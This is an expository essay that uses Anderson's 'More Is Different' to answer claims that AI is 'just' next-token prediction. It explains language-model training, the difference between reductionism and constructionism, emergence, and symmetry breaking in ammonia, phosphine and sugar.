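# "More Is Different" as a Reply to the Claim That AI Is "Just" Next-Token Prediction

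## The "just" dismissal of AI and the 1972 paper used against it

Philip W. Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is a four-page article in the journal *Science* about how the sciences fit together. Anderson, an American physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, agreed with nearly all his colleagues that everything in nature obeys the same few fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. He argued that crystals, cells and societies each need their own concepts, and that finding those concepts is as fundamental as finding the laws.

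People now cite "More Is Different" against a common way of dismissing AI systems, although the article is not about artificial intelligence. Those who dismiss AI this way describe a system in simple low-level terms (it is "just" statistics, or matrix multiplication, or a program that predicts the next word) and infer from that description a limit on what the system can do or how much it matters. This inference can be called *reductive dismissal*.

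### What people conclude from "just"

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this habit "Justaism" in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, and wrote out its creed. According to the creed, GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator (a formula fitted to examples), gigantic autocomplete, or stochastic parrot. From this it "follows" (the quotation marks are Aaronson's) that AI taking over from humanity is justa science-fiction fantasy, or maybe a cynical distraction from more immediate harms. There is no argument connecting these descriptions of a machine to the forecast about the world.

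The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that people keep using the phrase after others have refuted one version or another because nobody ever agreed on which claim it makes. Looser forms are common, and Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia collected several from social media in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), including "fancy autocomplete" and the one in his title.

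People use the word "just" to make three separate claims about an AI system: that it lacks some ability, that it cannot be dangerous, and that it has no mind. Tyler Austin Harper made the first in *The Atlantic* in June 2025, arguing that language models cannot understand anything because they make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who criticized his article in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, adds that he still uses it to rebut forecasts that AI will soon transform employment.

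In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, the statistician William Briggs argues that there is no chance computers pose an "existential" threat, because they are collections of electronic switches that differ from a wooden abacus only in degree. He does grant that bad people can put them to evil use. Anderson's title contradicts Briggs's premise that the difference is only one of degree. Briggs supports that premise by pointing out that a computer running at one tick a day passes through the same states as a fast one. This is true, but Anderson's "more" refers to how many parts a thing has and how they interact, not to how fast it runs.

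*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a September 2026 column on TechCentral.ie, argues that language models are a mechanised version of cutting up texts and rearranging the pieces. It concludes that they cannot reason, have no mind, and so cannot "decide to wipe out humanity".

This section is about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. It leaves aside whether AI has a mind, because the answers do not depend on each other. As Aaronson says in his talk, whether AI will surpass people at every task or take over from them is an empirical question, and someone could answer yes to both and still deny that AI will ever "truly think", or the reverse. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and only seems to learn, Aaronson replied that it will then only seem to change civilisation.

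Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) describes language models much as Harper does, as rapidly generating statistical predictions, and concludes that AI threatens catastrophe *because* it isn't intelligent and organisations have put it in charge of consequential decisions anyway. One can dispute that conclusion, but the argument is enough to show that "it can't really think" doesn't imply "it can't do much harm" without a further premise.

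Much current scepticism about extinction from AI doesn't rest on calling AI "just" a next-token predictor. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The columnist Michael Hiltzik replied in the Los Angeles Times with *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He relies on a study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the Rand Corporation, a policy research institute. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate, and judged that anyone trying to end humanity by these means would face significant constraints, though they could not rule it out. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing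 harms and from the power of AI companies. These arguments concern weapons, institutions and incentives, so showing that AI is more than a next-token predictor would not answer them.

### What "next-token predictor" gets right and what it omits

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell define large language models as deep neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or token accurately.

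A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The input arrives as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies that list by a table of weights (a matrix), applies a simple rule to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch describes the architecture of language models as "just a vast number of vector and matrix operations". He isn't dismissing the models; he is struck by how simple the machinery is compared with what it achieves.

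Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out as random numbers, and training changes them. For a language model the training material is text that a program has chopped into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Take the sentence "The kettle began to boil". The network receives the first four words and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "boil" a probability *p*. The penalty for that prediction is −ln *p*: zero if the network was certain and right, about 0.7 if *p* was one half, about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. The average of these penalties over a long text of *T* tokens is the *loss*:

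L(w) = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before t)

Here *w* stands for all the weights together, since changing them changes every probability in the sum. Gradient descent is the procedure for lowering the loss. For each weight, a computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that one weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

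new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Training adjusts all the weights at once, on one batch of text after another, an enormous number of times. The procedure doesn't mention grammar, kettles or arithmetic. The network comes to encode information about such things only because doing so lowered the loss. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes an early case in which a researcher named Radford trained a network to predict the next character in a collection of reviews. The network learned to track whether a review was happy or angry, since that helped it predict the next character.

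The label is accurate in two respects. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next token, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce a paragraph, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The label "just next-token prediction" leaves out the training that comes afterwards. Piper shows the difference with the "base" version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which was trained only to predict text. She asked it who was president in 1880, and it continued the text like a garbled history book, describing a president who resigned under fire and then won election to Congress. Text prediction alone had not trained it to answer, because in ordinary text a question is often followed by more text on the same subject. Engineers turn a base model into a chatbot with further rounds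 of training. They first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly scored responses more likely. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to score answers as those people would. In another version, a program scores answers by a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

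Because of these stages, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) write in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is often factually incorrect to say language models are trained only to predict the next token. They also grant that the vast majority of the data and computing power still goes into the prediction stage. That seems at odds with Piper's stronger claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from what engineers do later. Her demonstration isn't strong evidence for this, since GPT-2 differs from Claude in size as well as in tuning, and she admits GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. Aaronson's comparison is evidence against her claim. He says that before any reinforcement learning, GPT-4 already seemed smarter than GPT-3, and GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2, when the main difference was how much computing power and text had gone into training them.

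One of Piper's readers objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that later training only shifts the predictions. I think the two sides are partly arguing over a verb.

After tuning, the network still returns a probability for each possible next token, so the reader is right about the form of the output. Before tuning, a probability of 0.3 is an estimate of how often a document like this one would continue with that token. After tuning, it no longer is, because the rewards have pushed the number up or down for other reasons. Scott Alexander makes a different argument from Piper's in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that the dismissal would fail even for a pure predictor, because it confuses the process that shaped a system with the way the system works.

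### Anderson's paper and its target

Anderson was arguing with other physicists. He worked on magnets and superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He first made the argument in a 1967 lecture at the University of California's La Jolla campus and expanded it for *Science* in 1972. *Philip Warren Anderson*, a biographical memoir by Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), dates the lecture to 1969, but the article's own footnote gives 1967. The memoir quotes his longtime collaborator T. V. Ramakrishnan, who remembered the period as one when people equated "real science" with reductionism. By that standard, Anderson's work on what large numbers of atoms do together, under laws already known, did not count as real science.

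Anderson was opposing a passage by Victor Weisskopf, a theoretical physicist who had directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Weisskopf distinguished "intensive" research, which seeks fundamental laws, from "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using laws already known. He counted high-energy physics and a good part of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. He observed that there is always much less intensive research, and that each new law leads to a large amount of work applying it.

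Weisskopf called both kinds dimensions of basic research and wasn't disparaging either. Anderson was provoked by how others used the distinction. At a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), he had heard a leader in materials science quote the passage and urge the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems. Only extensive science remained, which the speaker seemed to equate with designing devices. The argument is that if we know the laws that govern something, there is nothing fundamental left to find out about it.

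Anderson replied that being able to reduce everything to simple laws doesn't mean we can rebuild the universe from them. He ordered the sciences from particle physics up through many-body physics, chemistry, molecular biology, cell biology and so on to the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the one below, but he denied that any science is "just" an applied version of another. Each needs new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much inspiration as the previous science did.

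Near the end of the paper, Anderson criticised a second "only". He thought the arrogance of the particle physicist might be a thing of the past (the discoverer of the positron had said that "the rest is chemistry"), but some molecular biologists seemed determined to reduce everything about the human organism to "only" chemistry, from the common cold to the religious instinct. He replied that there are surely more levels of organisation between human behaviour and DNA than between DNA and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. He was objecting to the word "only" rather than to the chemistry, and a few lines earlier he had praised the reduction of genetics to biochemistry for giving biology a whole new aspect.

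Turner uses Anderson's 1972 article to argue that calling a frontier language model "just next-token prediction" is the same error as calling a person just a collection of atoms. Both descriptions, he writes, are defensible but leave out everything interesting. The comparison shows that a correct low-level description can leave out what matters most. It can't show that a given system has anything like that to leave out, since a heap of gravel is also a collection of atoms. Turner also presents the article as a statement about "emergence", a word that, as Chandra and colleagues remark, Anderson never used in it.

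Sceptics also use the article. Hiltzik's column quotes Mitchell's criticism of misleading human metaphors for AI. She works at the Santa Fe Institute, which Anderson helped to found. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, she and the Krakauers use the phrase "more is different" to ask whether language models have emergent intelligence, without assuming that they do.

Anderson was also arguing against a different claim from the modern one. He was defending the standing of certain kinds of research, and nobody at that meeting doubted that superconductors work. People who say "just a next-token predictor" are usually making a claim about what the machine will never do. Anderson's reasons came from molecules, crystals and superconductors, where size and symmetry have specific effects that physicists can write down. Which of those reasons apply to a network whose weights were fitted to text,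 and what do they let us conclude about what such a system can do, or whether it could be dangerous?

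## Reducing is not reconstructing: the two hypotheses

Anderson distinguished two hypotheses. The *reductionist hypothesis*, which he accepted, is that the same fundamental laws govern our minds, our bodies and all the matter we know in any detail, and that we know those laws pretty well except under extreme conditions. The *constructionist hypothesis*, which he denied, is that someone who knows the laws can reconstruct the universe from them.

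The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because both connect the laws to the world, but they do so in opposite directions. To reduce a magnet, you start with one that somebody has already found and show that its parts account for it by obeying the laws. To reconstruct it, you have to derive magnets from the laws alone, without ever having seen one.

Chess has the same gap on a small scale. The rules fit on a page, every game obeys them, and you can explain any position in a finished game by listing the moves that led to it. But the fork, the passed pawn and the advice to castle early aren't in the rules. Players discovered them by playing. Even though every game obeys the rules, someone who has them won't know what will happen without also being able to work out the consequences and recognise the ones that matter, and Anderson is attacking the assumption that somebody can.

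His reason is that you can't understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from the behaviour of a few. He warns against taking this to mean that large things obey different fundamental laws. Physicists do need general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for atoms, but all ordinary matter, from a single molecule to a block of metal, obeys the same electrodynamics and quantum theory, and new behaviour still appears in large collections.

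### The table of sciences

Anderson ordered the sciences in two columns, by the rule that "the elementary entities of science X obey the laws of science Y".

| Science X | Science Y |
|---|---|
| Solid-state or many-body physics | Elementary particle physics |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| … | … |
| Psychology | Physiology |
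| Social sciences | Psychology |

Each row is a reductionist claim. For instance, cells consist of molecules, and those molecules obey the laws of molecular biology. Calling cell biology "just applied" molecular biology makes a constructionist claim about the same row, that someone who had mastered molecular biology would already have everything needed to work out how cells behave. Anderson accepts the reductionist claim in every row but rejects the constructionist one.

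Two decades later, Anderson was still objecting to the word "applied". *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991) quotes two physicists who had written in The New York Times that branches of physics other than particle physics do not search for fundamental laws "as such" but only apply laws known since the 1920s. Anderson replies by listing some of the ideas those branches had produced, starting with broken symmetry, and asking what they were if not fundamental.

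### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use *emergence* for two different relations between a whole and its parts. In *weak* emergence, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their laws, but people need new concepts to find it or understand it. In *strong* emergence, even a perfect reasoner who knew everything about the parts couldn't deduce the behaviour of the whole.

Readers often place Anderson on the strong side, or close to it. An annotator of an online copy of his article wrote that Anderson "opposes reductionist views of science". The cosmologist George Ellis, in his 2016 book *How Can Physics Underlie the Mind?*, also appears to present him as an anti-reductionist. Yet Ellis grants in *Physics and the Real World* (2005) that everything, including ourselves, consists of the same fundamental particles under the same forces. So both camps agree about what things consist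 of but disagree about whether the behaviour of the whole follows from that.

In *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, nuclear physicists Luu and Meißner (2019) argue that Ellis misread the article. They point to Anderson's statement that "we must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept", and note that he counts superconductivity as something the known laws explain, even if the explanation took decades. They find no passage where he argues that no one could, in principle, deduce the higher-level concepts from the lower level.

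Luu and Meißner compare Anderson's remark that each level can require "a whole new conceptual structure" to their own daily work. Quarks and gluons make up protons and neutrons, but physicists studying an atomic nucleus calculate with protons and neutrons, because nuclear energies are too low to resolve the quarks inside them. The laws of the quark theory still hold when physicists use these new concepts. The theory's symmetries restrict which forces can act between a proton and a neutron. Physicists compute the strengths of those forces from the quark theory when they can and otherwise fit them to experiments.

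This is the right reading of the 1972 article, though some of Anderson's later remarks fit it less well. In 1991 he described emergent properties as ones that "do not preexist in a system or substrate". *Facing Up* (Anderson 2002), a review of a book of essays with the same title, rejects the opinion that biology and economics have no freestanding principles. His reason is that some generalisations, such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution, appear in many sciences and don't necessarily involve the details of the underlying fields. Although his claim sounds like strong emergence, this reason doesn't require it, because a principle that holds for many different kinds of parts can still follow from each kind.

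### What "cannot reconstruct" could mean

Anderson's denial that we can reconstruct the world from its laws is open to three readings, and they differ a lot in strength.

One reading is that we have the equations, but the calculations are too long to carry out. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, explain why this happens in quantum mechanics. A particle's wavefunction is the mathematical object that contains everything the theory predicts about it. If a computer needs N numbers to store the wavefunction of one particle, it needs Nᵏ numbers to store the wavefunction of *k* particles. If N is a thousand, ten particles need 10³⁰ numbers. Laughlin and Pines put the limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles, and they say that no computer will ever break it. Physicists get past ten by approximating, and those approximations have explained the size of atoms and the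 strength of chemical bonds.

On the concept reading, even if the calculation were finished, you would still need to know what to look for in the result. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, the particle physicist Steven Weinberg (1987) imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape. He asks how you would ever recognise turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Someone would have to think of temperature before they could find it in the tape.

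The in-principle reading is strong emergence, meaning that the behaviour wouldn't follow from the lower-level laws even if we had unlimited computing power and imagination.

These are separate failures, and one can occur without the others. Mathematicians have also proved that no procedure can compute certain properties of infinitely large systems, which is different from a sum that takes too long to compute. Anderson wrote that we should expect synthesis, the step from parts to whole, to be "all but impossible", which leaves open what the obstacle is.

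### Thirty years of superconductivity

Anderson's main historical example was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance at low temperature. According to Times Higher Education's *Still seduced by the final theory*, physicists discovered the effect in 1911 but did not explain it adequately until 1957, after many ingenious attempts had failed. By Anderson's account, for the last 30 of those years they had every fundamental law they needed. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer produced the explanation, known as the BCS theory.

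The difficulty of the full calculation can't explain the delay in understanding superconductivity, because that calculation was as impossible in 1957 as it had been in 1927. Even now, nobody has solved the exact equations for all the particles in a piece of metal. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer instead built a simplified model in which only electrons within a narrow range of momentum attract one another, slightly, through vibrations in the crystal.

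The explanation of superconductivity came in 1957 because somebody had the right idea. Electrons repel each other, and it took some imagination to suppose that a faint attraction between them could reorganise a whole metal. But Weinberg (2008), in *From BCS to the LHC*, remarks that the BCS paper never mentions spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system settles into a state with less symmetry than its laws. He argues that an approximate model doesn't explain why the resistance is exactly zero rather than very small, and that only the broken symmetry does. The paper that explained superconductivity therefore lacked the concept that accounts for the most striking fact about superconductors, which is good evidence for the concept reading.

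Superconductivity is poor evidence for strong emergence. In Weinberg's view, the most important thing about the 1957 theory was that it needed no new particles or forces. This had been unclear before then. In 1933 the physicist Walter Meissner was still asking whether the known charged particles carried the current in a superconductor. Some physicists were disappointed that the explanation was so ordinary.

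Meissner's question also complicates Anderson's story a little. Physicists had all the laws they needed for 30 years but didn't know it. Some of the delay may have come from doubt about whether the laws were complete, as well as from the lack of a concept, though it is hard to say how much.

### Weinberg's arrows

Weinberg was Anderson's main opponent on these questions. In 1987 American particle physicists wanted Congress to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring-shaped particle accelerator 53 miles around with an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Weinberg testified for it and Anderson against it. Weinberg thought he couldn't make the case for it without claiming that particle physics is in some sense more fundamental than other physics.

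Weinberg made the claim using *arrows of explanation*. When scientists discover a general truth, they ask why it holds, and part of the answer is always some other general truth. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so an arrow runs between them. If you keep asking why, Weinberg says, you eventually arrive at the very small. He thinks that until quite recently most scientists believed the arrows led to many unconnected sources, and he calls the discovery that they seem to converge perhaps the greatest in science.

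Weinberg agrees with Anderson on nearly everything about concepts. He doesn't expect the other sciences to become branches of particle physics. He says no one could have understood phase transitions (abrupt changes of state, like freezing) from atomic physics "without creative new scientific ideas", and he cites "More Is Different" as a neat summary of emergence. But he asks whether anyone doubts that real materials behave this way *because of* the particles in them.

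In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, Weinberg separated reductionism as a research programme from reductionism as a view of nature. He argued that a weather forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but that this is a fact about how to do forecasting. There are still no independent laws of weather, because cold fronts are the way they are because of the properties of air and water vapour, which chemistry and physics explain in turn. He added that cold fronts also depend on historical accidents, such as the size and orbit of the Earth, which the laws don't fix.

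Anderson replied in his 2002 review of Weinberg's *Facing Up* that he disagreed with one per cent of Weinberg's opinions. He found the arrows comforting because they give us confidence in our explanations, but he thought science was "more web than tree", with generalisations that connect distant sciences without passing through particle physics. The physicist Andrew Steane has drawn another alternative to Weinberg's diagram, and the physics blog Condensed Concepts (2024) shows the two together. Steane's arrows run both ways between physics, chemistry and biology. The upward arrows mean that the lower science supports the higher one and physically embodies it. The downward arrows mean that the higher science displays structures that the lower one permits and that make sense in their own terms.

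A person could accept both Steane's picture and Weinberg's, because "What makes this happen?" and "What do I need to think about to understand it?" are different questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Anderson's attack on constructionism is about understanding, so Weinberg's arrows don't refute it, even if they are all correct.

Weinberg admits that the arrows have a weakness too, since often nobody can follow one. For chemistry, he can point to a known method that would calculate anything, given a big enough computer and enough patience. But he says that physicists in 1987 had no method for getting from the theory of quarks to the way a uranium nucleus splits. Most of them were still convinced that the theory explains it "in principle", and he says he isn't sure what this means.

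### Was the gap only in our ingenuity?

A critic can object that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's theory showed how to derive superconductivity from the known laws, and that this derivation must have been possible in 1927 too. On this view, physicists hadn't found it only because nobody was clever enough, so "more is different" describes a limit of physicists rather than a property of metals.

Luu and Meißner hold a general version of this view. They say the rainbow could have passed for strong emergence in biblical times, before people worked out how water droplets refract light. They regard "strongly emergent" as a temporary label for whatever nobody has explained yet. They also describe a case in which physicists had a working higher-level theory years before anyone finished the full lower-level calculation. In the 1930s Werner Heisenberg, Hans Euler and Bernhard Kockel described how light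 scatters off light at low energies, using a theory that left electrons out. In 1951 physicists finished the calculation with electrons included, and its results agreed with the simpler theory in the range where that theory was supposed to work.

The objection is a good one against strong emergence, but it mostly restates Anderson's point. The constructionist hypothesis is a claim about what someone can do starting from the laws, so a derivation found only after people knew the result is weak support for it. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer knew that superconductors existed because experimenters had discovered superconductivity in 1911. Suppose nobody had. A physicist in 1930 could still have said, correctly, that a metal is just nuclei and electrons obeying known equations. Although a derivation existed in principle, that description would not have told him that some metals lose all their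 electrical resistance, and he would have been wrong to conclude that they couldn't.

### Laughlin and Pines go further

Robert Laughlin, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, and David Pines go further. The "Theory of Everything" in their title is the ordinary quantum equation for electrons and nuclei. They accept that it is correct for air, water, rocks, fire and people, but claim that some facts about ordinary matter cannot be deduced from it.

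Laughlin and Pines start from the fact that a superconducting ring holds magnetic flux only in whole multiples of a fixed unit, which depends only on Planck's constant, the speed of light and the charge of the electron. Experimenters can therefore use a lump of metal containing an enormous number of particles to measure a combination of fundamental constants very accurately. But any calculation that starts from the particles is approximate, and Laughlin and Pines argue that approximate calculations can't predict exact results. They conclude that the exactness must come from a "higher organizing principle", in this case broken symmetry, which would still give exact results if the Theory of Everything were different. They tell physicists who keep trying to deduce the exact result from the Theory of Everything to face the truth that "there is no link".

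Weinberg agrees that the exact properties of superconductors follow from the broken symmetry alone, whatever mechanism breaks it. But those properties are still linked to the microscopic laws. The approximate model of 1957 supports the conclusion that the symmetry breaks, and the exact properties then follow from the broken symmetry. In the same way, a rough look at a flat shape can establish that it has three straight sides, and it then follows that its angles add up to exactly 180 degrees. The symmetry also belongs to the microscopic laws, so if those laws were changed to remove it, the exact properties would no longer be guaranteed. The organising principle is independent of a remarkable number of details, but it still depends on the laws.

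Laughlin and Pines have a harder case in the cuprates, certain copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. They wrote in 2000 that deduction from the microscopic equations "probably cannot explain as a matter of principle" how these materials behave. But a physicist in 1950 could have written the same sentence about ordinary superconductors. A long failure to explain something is compatible with both strong emergence and everyone having missed an idea.

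Luu and Meißner go too far the other way when they compare strong emergence to astrology on the grounds that it makes no testable predictions. Their own claim, that the behaviour is deducible in principle even if nobody ever manages to deduce it, isn't easy to test either. Past cases support them, since the rainbow and ordinary superconductivity were both eventually explained from more basic laws, but such cases can't prove the general claim.

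In their most useful sentence, Laughlin and Pines make the more modest claim that someone locked in a room with the equation for a system won't work out the rules of its large-scale behaviour without experiments as a guide. This is the concept reading again, and Weinberg, Anderson, and Luu and Meißner could all accept it.

It is also the only one of the three readings that applies easily to a neural network. A computer calculates the network's output from its weights and input every time someone uses the system, so the next output can be found by doing the arithmetic. For the same reason, nothing the network outputs could be strongly emergent relative to its weights. Anyone who invokes Anderson against "it's just next-token prediction" therefore has to mean that a correct account of the arithmetic, or of the training objective, doesn't supply the concepts needed to foresee what the system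 can do. That claim is enough to block the inference that a system can't do something because it is "just" predicting the next token.

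## Broken symmetry step by step, from ammonia to crystals

Anderson thought that physicists who study solids and liquids had begun to explain, through broken symmetry, how large collections of particles come to behave differently from small ones. He introduced the idea with the ammonia molecule, which he had worked with as a graduate student, and then asked what changes as the objects get bigger.

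A *symmetry* is a change that leaves something the same. A snowflake looks the same after a sixth of a turn. The laws that govern ordinary molecules also have a symmetry, mirror symmetry, which physicists call *parity*. If you filmed a molecule and flipped the film left to right, it would still show something those laws allow.

### Ammonia

Chemists describe the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms at the corners of the base and one nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so one end of the pyramid is negative and the other positive, which gives it an *electric dipole moment*. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his nuclear physics professor was proving that nothing has a dipole moment. The proof relied only on the symmetry of space and time, so it should have held for molecules as well as nuclei.

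It did hold, because the professor said only that no *stationary state* has a dipole moment. A stationary state doesn't change over time, but the pyramid does change. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the molecule inside out like an umbrella. It doesn't have enough energy to get over the barrier in between, but quantum mechanics gives it some chance of crossing anyway, a process called *tunnelling*. Anderson puts the frequency of this inversion at about 3×10¹⁰ per second.

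The calculation is short, and Branson (2013), in *The Ammonia Molecule (Maser)*, sets it out in lecture notes that follow Richard Feynman's treatment. Call the pyramid L when the nitrogen is on one side and R when it is on the other. The molecule's state is a combination aL + bR, where a² and b² are the probabilities of finding the nitrogen on each side. A two-by-two table, or matrix, holds the energies:

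| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | E₀ | −A |
| R | −A | E₀ |

The two pyramids are mirror images, so they must have the same energy E₀. This is the only use of the symmetry. The number A measures how easily the molecule tunnels from one pyramid to the other.

In a stationary state, multiplying by the matrix only rescales the pair (a, b) by a number E, which is the state's energy. That gives two equations:

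E₀a − Ab = Ea

−Aa + E₀b = Eb

Rearranged, they say that (E₀ − E)a = Ab and (E₀ − E)b = Aa. Multiplying these together gives (E₀ − E)² = A², so E is either E₀ − A or E₀ + A. For the lower energy b = a, and for the higher one b = −a. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the stationary states are

(L + R)/√2, with energy E₀ − A

(L − R)/√2, with energy E₀ + A

In both, the nitrogen is equally likely to be on either side. If L has dipole moment +μ and R has −μ, the average is ½μ − ½μ = 0, as the professor had proved.

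A molecule that starts as L is in neither of these states. Its chance of being R after a time t is sin²(At/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, so it goes to R and back 2A/h times a second. Jona-Lasinio, Presilla and Toninelli (2002), in *Interaction induced localization in a gas of pyramidal molecules*, take the gap 2A to be 0.81 cm⁻¹, a unit spectroscopists use for energy. Multiplying this by the speed of light in centimetres per second gives a frequency of about 2.4×10¹⁰ per second, close to Anderson's round figure.

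The stationary states are equal mixtures of L and R however small A is, as long as it isn't zero. A smaller A only makes the molecule take longer to turn inside out.

### Phosphine and the figure that fails

Anderson then moved to heavier molecules of the same shape. Phosphine, PH₃, has a phosphorus atom in place of the nitrogen and is twice as heavy as ammonia. He wrote that it inverts at one-tenth of ammonia's frequency, which would be about 3 billion times a second.

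That figure is too high by a factor of about a billion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, solved the quantum equations for the motion of phosphine's nuclei and found that the gap in its lowest state is about 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹, or roughly three inversions a second. The exact number is uncertain, but no plausible error would bring it close to Anderson's. Experimenters had looked for the gap for more than 80 years without seeing it.

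The gap widens if the molecule is already vibrating in the umbrella motion. Sousa-Silva and colleagues predicted a gap of 10⁻⁵ cm⁻¹ with three units of that vibration, 10⁻⁴ with four, and 0.6 with nine, which is nearly the gap in ammonia that isn't vibrating. They expected the gap to be observable from four units upward, because below that, small energy shifts from the nuclei's magnetism would hide it. The evidence so far fits this. *Symmetry classification of hyperfine rovibrational molecular phase space* (2026) reports that a high-resolution search at three units found nothing, and it calls phosphine "a rigid pyramid".

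The error doesn't weaken Anderson's claim that inversion disappears along the sequence, since the inversion rate actually drops far more steeply than he thought. But the steeper drop is hard to explain by size, because ammonia and phosphine both have four atoms. Weight doesn't explain much of it either, because inversion mostly moves the light hydrogens, which are the same in both molecules.

The steepness comes from how tunnelling works. Roughly, A is proportional to

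exp(−c × w × √(mV))

where w is the width of the barrier, V its height, m the mass that has to move and c a constant. Because these quantities are in an exponent, modest changes in them change A enormously. Replacing ammonia's hydrogens with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, leaves the barrier the same, and the gap falls from 0.81 to 0.053 cm⁻¹ in the values that Jona-Lasinio and colleagues use. That is a factor of 15 from mass alone. Phosphine's much larger drop comes mainly from its barrier, which is much higher and wider than ammonia's.

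Anderson's next molecule was phosphorus trifluoride, which has fluorine atoms in place of phosphine's hydrogens. He said that nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, but that in theory it would invert "in a reasonable time". The second claim now looks doubtful, because fluorine is 19 times as heavy as hydrogen and phosphine already inverts ten billion times more slowly than ammonia.

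### Sugar

Sugar has about 40 atoms, and Anderson says it no longer makes sense to expect the molecule to invert. Sugar is *chiral*, which means that a molecule can't be rotated to match its mirror image, just as a left hand can't be rotated to match a right hand. An inverted ammonia molecule, by contrast, is just the original pyramid upside down. Every sugar molecule that a living organism makes twists in the same direction, and neither tunnelling nor heat at normal temperatures ever reverses it. Anderson concludes that the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken".

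The symmetry laws still hold, because they apply equally to left-handed and right-handed sugar. When chemists synthesise sugar in a reaction close to equilibrium, they get equal numbers of both on average. The batch as a whole is therefore symmetrical even though each molecule is not, and it took living matter to produce a surplus of one kind.

Sugar can be left- or right-handed, even though it is just nuclei and electrons governed by mirror-symmetric laws, and there is a theorem that the stationary states of such a system have no handedness. A reductive dismissal would conclude from these correct premises that sugar can't be handed. The argument fails because sugar isn't in a stationary state, and the change that the theorem requires would take far too long for anyone to see.

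Slow tunnelling explains why a left-handed molecule stays left-handed, but not why we find left- or right-handed molecules in the first place, when the stationary states are equal mixtures of the two. The physicist Friedrich Hund raised this problem, now called Hund's paradox, in 1927. *Hund's paradox and the collisional stabilization of chiral molecules* (2008) argues that collisions can resolve it but slow tunnelling can't. Particles scatter differently off the two forms, so each collision ties the molecule's handedness to the state of its surroundings, and a mixture of left and right very quickly stops behaving like a mixture. Physicists call this decoherence. According to *Chiral environment effects on the dynamics of a central chiral molecule* (2025), it is one of the most accepted solutions to the paradox.

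The surroundings matter more as A gets smaller, which you can see by adding one term to the matrix. Suppose some influence lowers the energy of L by ε and raises the energy of R by ε:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| L | E₀ − ε | −A |
| R | −A | E₀ + ε |

The lowest state now leans towards L, and its average dipole moment is

μ × ε/√(A² + ε²)

The ratio of ε to A determines how much of the full dipole moment appears. A minute influence of 10⁻⁸ cm⁻¹ produces about 25 billionths of it in ammonia, where A is about 0.4 cm⁻¹, but more than 99.99 per cent of it in phosphine, where A is about 5×10⁻¹¹ cm⁻¹. For a sugar, A is smaller still, so almost any influence is enough to break the symmetry.

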